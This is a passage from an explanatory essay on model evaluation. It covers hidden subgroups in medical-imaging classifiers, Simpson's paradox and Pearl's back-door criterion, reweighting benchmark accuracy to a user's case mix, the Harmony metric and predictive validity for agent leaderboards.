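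Retesting on fresh data is often a better use of effort. If the hospital retests only the flagged slices, each on 50 new X-rays, the number of false alarms falls from five to about 0.25 on average. A slice with a true accuracy of 76% has about a 63% chance of failing both tests. The new X-rays also give a fairer estimate of the size of the problem, because the hospital picked these slices for their poor results on the first test. OODSelect's inverted subsets passed a similar check on new models, but a hospital would need to run the check on new patients.

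### Hidden groups in medical images

People can list only the slices they know exist. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known demonstration in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied a classifier for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. The classifier had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one.

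About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The classifier therefore did better on patients whom doctors had already treated than on untreated patients, whose lives might depend on the diagnosis. The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent, because the overall figure should be about 0.91 with those shares if all three use the same comparison X-rays, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is still large.

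Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups:

- A specialist lists the important subgroups beforehand and labels them. On hip X-rays, this showed that a model which found 98% of all fractures found only 90% of the subtle ones. But it can't reveal a group that the specialist didn't think of.
- A specialist looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains, but rare groups are easy to overlook.
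- A program clusters the images by the model's internal representation of them, and people inspect the clusters with many errors. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error one. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, the same method failed to separate the known subgroups.

Later researchers have run into the same limits. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which models fail don't always match the patient data developers have. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), clustering is inherently difficult because training teaches networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners. A group defined by such a difference may therefore be hard to see in the model's internal representation, even if the model does badly on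 it.

Reporting standards have moved towards naming subsets in advance. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* asks developers to identify relevant subsets of the test data, and says that performance on subsets matters for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, also asks for confidence intervals, which are essential for small groups. The hip study had only 38 subtle fractures, so the standard error of its 90% figure is about 5 percentage points.

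Comparing groups can mislead even when they are correctly named, because they overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined errors on mammograms, accounting for relations between age, race, breast density and the type of abnormality. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, still raised the risk of a missed finding. Race and breast density had no significant association with missed findings, although density did affect false alarms. A hospital that compared raw error rates by race could easily attribute errors to the wrong characteristic.

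### When to act on the pooled figures

In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) explains that the most finely divided figures are not always the right ones to use. Even when the numbers are the same, people should use the split figures in some situations and the pooled figures in others, depending on what causes what.

In Simpson's table of 52 patients, the treatment helped both men and women but appeared to have no effect when the two groups were combined. Doctors should use the separate figures for men and women in this case, because the treatment can't change a patient's sex.

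The same numbers could instead describe patients grouped by whether their blood pressure was low or high after the treatment. Low blood pressure takes the place of being male, so 13 of the 40 treated patients have it, compared with 7 of the 12 untreated ones. If the patients were otherwise alike, the drug raised blood pressure, which made recovery less likely and cancelled out the drug's benefit. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would hide that harm, so doctors should use the pooled figures, which show that the drug does no good overall.

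Pearl's rule, the back-door criterion, is to split by a variable if the treatment doesn't affect it and splitting blocks every non-causal route between treatment and outcome. Checking that the variable came before the treatment isn't enough, because splitting by some earlier variables creates a false association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that any data that could come from the version with men and women could also come from a version like the one with blood pressure, so no statistical test can tell them apart. It also says philosophers still debate whether Pearl has correctly explained why reversals seem paradoxical.

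Causes matter less for a forecast than for estimating the effect of a change, such as switching from one language model to another. A committee that knows an applicant's career age should use it if it improves the forecast, whatever the reason. A company comparing two models can split its results by the customer's language, because the model doesn't affect it. But it shouldn't compare only answers of similar length, since a new model might be better because it explains more.

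### Matching the mix of cases

Sometimes a benchmark contains the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions. The remedy is to calculate the accuracy $A_k$ on each kind of case and weight it by the share $v_k$ that the user expects:

$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_k v_k A_k$$

For example, suppose a benchmark has 200 routine questions and 50 about contracts, but 60% of a law firm's questions are about contracts.

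| Model | Routine questions | Contract questions | Benchmark average | Firm's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 60% | 85.6% | 72.8% |
| B | 86% | 74% | 83.6% | 78.8% |

Model A scores higher on the benchmark, but B does better for the firm. B is the better choice for anyone whose questions are less than 70% routine.

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such weights can matter. On three benchmarks, random weights could change a model's accuracy by up to 10%, and on one of them the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. On a fourth, which tested news summaries, the ranking almost never changed. Other weightings, based on clusters of questions with similar results, moved some models by as many as five places. The models were from the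 time of GPT-4, and random weights don't represent any real user, so the figures show how sensitive those benchmarks were to weighting and don't estimate the error a typical buyer would make.

Reweighting fails when the benchmark has too few of the cases that matter. In the example, 50 contract questions account for most of the firm's weighted average. B's 6-point lead has a standard error of nearly 6 points if the two models' errors are unrelated. If the benchmark had no contract questions, reweighting could not help.

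Reweighting also fails if the firm's contract questions are harder or vaguer than the benchmark's, because weights change only how much each topic counts. Topic may also be the wrong way to group the questions. On a benchmark about whether one statement follows from another, Ailem and colleagues found that models tended to fail together on questions with similar reasons for failure, such as a need for arithmetic, and that similar wording didn't explain the pattern. Weighting those questions by topic would miss this pattern. A client who asks only about contracts should look at the contract column, because a weighted average still includes other topics.

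### Harmony

Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a measure called Harmony, to show whether a benchmark's average represents its parts. They group the questions into $k$ clusters by how similar a model's predicted answers are. If cluster $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the questions, the model's accuracy on it is $A_i$, and its overall accuracy is $\mu$, then

$$p_i = \frac{w_i\, e^{-((A_i-\mu)/b)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-((A_j-\mu)/b)^2}}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

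A cluster gets a large $p_i$ if it has many questions and an accuracy close to the average. Harmony, $H$, is 1 when all the $p_i$ are equal and close to 0 when one cluster dominates. The width $b$ is at least 2 points and is otherwise proportional to the typical distance of the clusters' accuracies from their median.

The team calculated Harmony for 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that it varied substantially between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as BoolQ, but often changed significantly on those with low Harmony, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA. They had removed more questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks, which could have caused the difference, but the pattern remained when they removed the same share from every benchmark.

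Harmony is less useful to someone with a particular group in mind. Because $b$ grows with the gaps between clusters, the measure largely ignores how big those gaps are. It also falls when clusters differ in size, even if the model does equally well on all of them. These invented cases show both problems:

| Accuracy on each cluster | Share of questions | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| 78%, 80%, 82% | Equal | 0.98 |
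| 60%, 80%, 100% | Equal | 0.98 |
| 80%, 80% | 90% and 10% | 0.47 |

The average describes the third benchmark perfectly and the second one badly, but Harmony ranks the second above the third. The team intended Harmony to measure how performance is spread over the clusters, not the size of the gaps. They recommend using it alongside separate results for each cluster, which are the useful part for a buyer.

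The clusters themselves can also be odd. On the physics test, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 24.5%, about what guessing among four options would give. But it scored 57% on one cluster and 0% on two others that together had about 26 questions, and those results are too uneven to be chance. One possible reason is that clusters built from predicted answers partly group questions by the answer a model tends to choose. This probably doesn't undermine the comparison of benchmarks, because Harmony scores based on a separate text model's clusters correlated at 0.90 with the original scores.

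### Ranking agents by predictive validity

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a position paper published in June 2026, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues propose that leaderboards for AI agents show how well a ranking holds up on new cases. They call this predictive validity and define it as the correlation between agents' ranks on known cases and on new ones. They say they have not tested the proposal.

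Three proposed tests use a benchmark of agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The easiest uses held-out tasks of the same kinds. A harder one ranks agents on five of the benchmark's six subsets and checks the ranking on the sixth, for example whether a ranking based on chillers holds for hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords the tasks, renames the equipment or adds irrelevant details.

The test on a sixth subset is close to the procedure above, and a company could run it on its own shortlist. The score proposed for ranking the agents is less convincing. Because a correlation describes a whole leaderboard and can't by itself place one agent above another, Patel and colleagues propose scoring each agent by its average result minus penalties for how much its rank varies between the three tests and how much its results vary between tasks. They leave the weights for later. An agent that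 comes fifth on two tests and first on the other would receive a larger penalty for rank variation than one that comes fifth on all three.

The evidence so far is limited. In a competition with 149 teams, public and hidden rankings correlated at 0.69 among 20 teams on planning and −0.13 among 13 teams on execution. The interval for the execution result runs from about −0.64 to +0.45, so the true correlation could be moderately positive.

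The team has also said it would call its position refuted unless the correlation between agents' rankings on known and new cases is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests. But noise alone could produce a correlation that low. If both rankings had a reliability of 0.80, agents with the same true order on known and new cases would still show a correlation of only about 0.80. A fairer threshold would be the correlation on held-out tasks of the same kinds, since only a drop below that on new equipment would show that the ranking fails to transfer.

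A fall in scores does not show that the ranking changed. Patel and colleagues report that success fell from 84% on bearings to 43% on motors in one study. If every agent lost the same 41 points, the agent at the top of the leaderboard would still be the best choice for motors, though a factory might decide not to use any of them. The proposed tests all run within the benchmark, so none would show how often operators at a real plant override the agent's advice.
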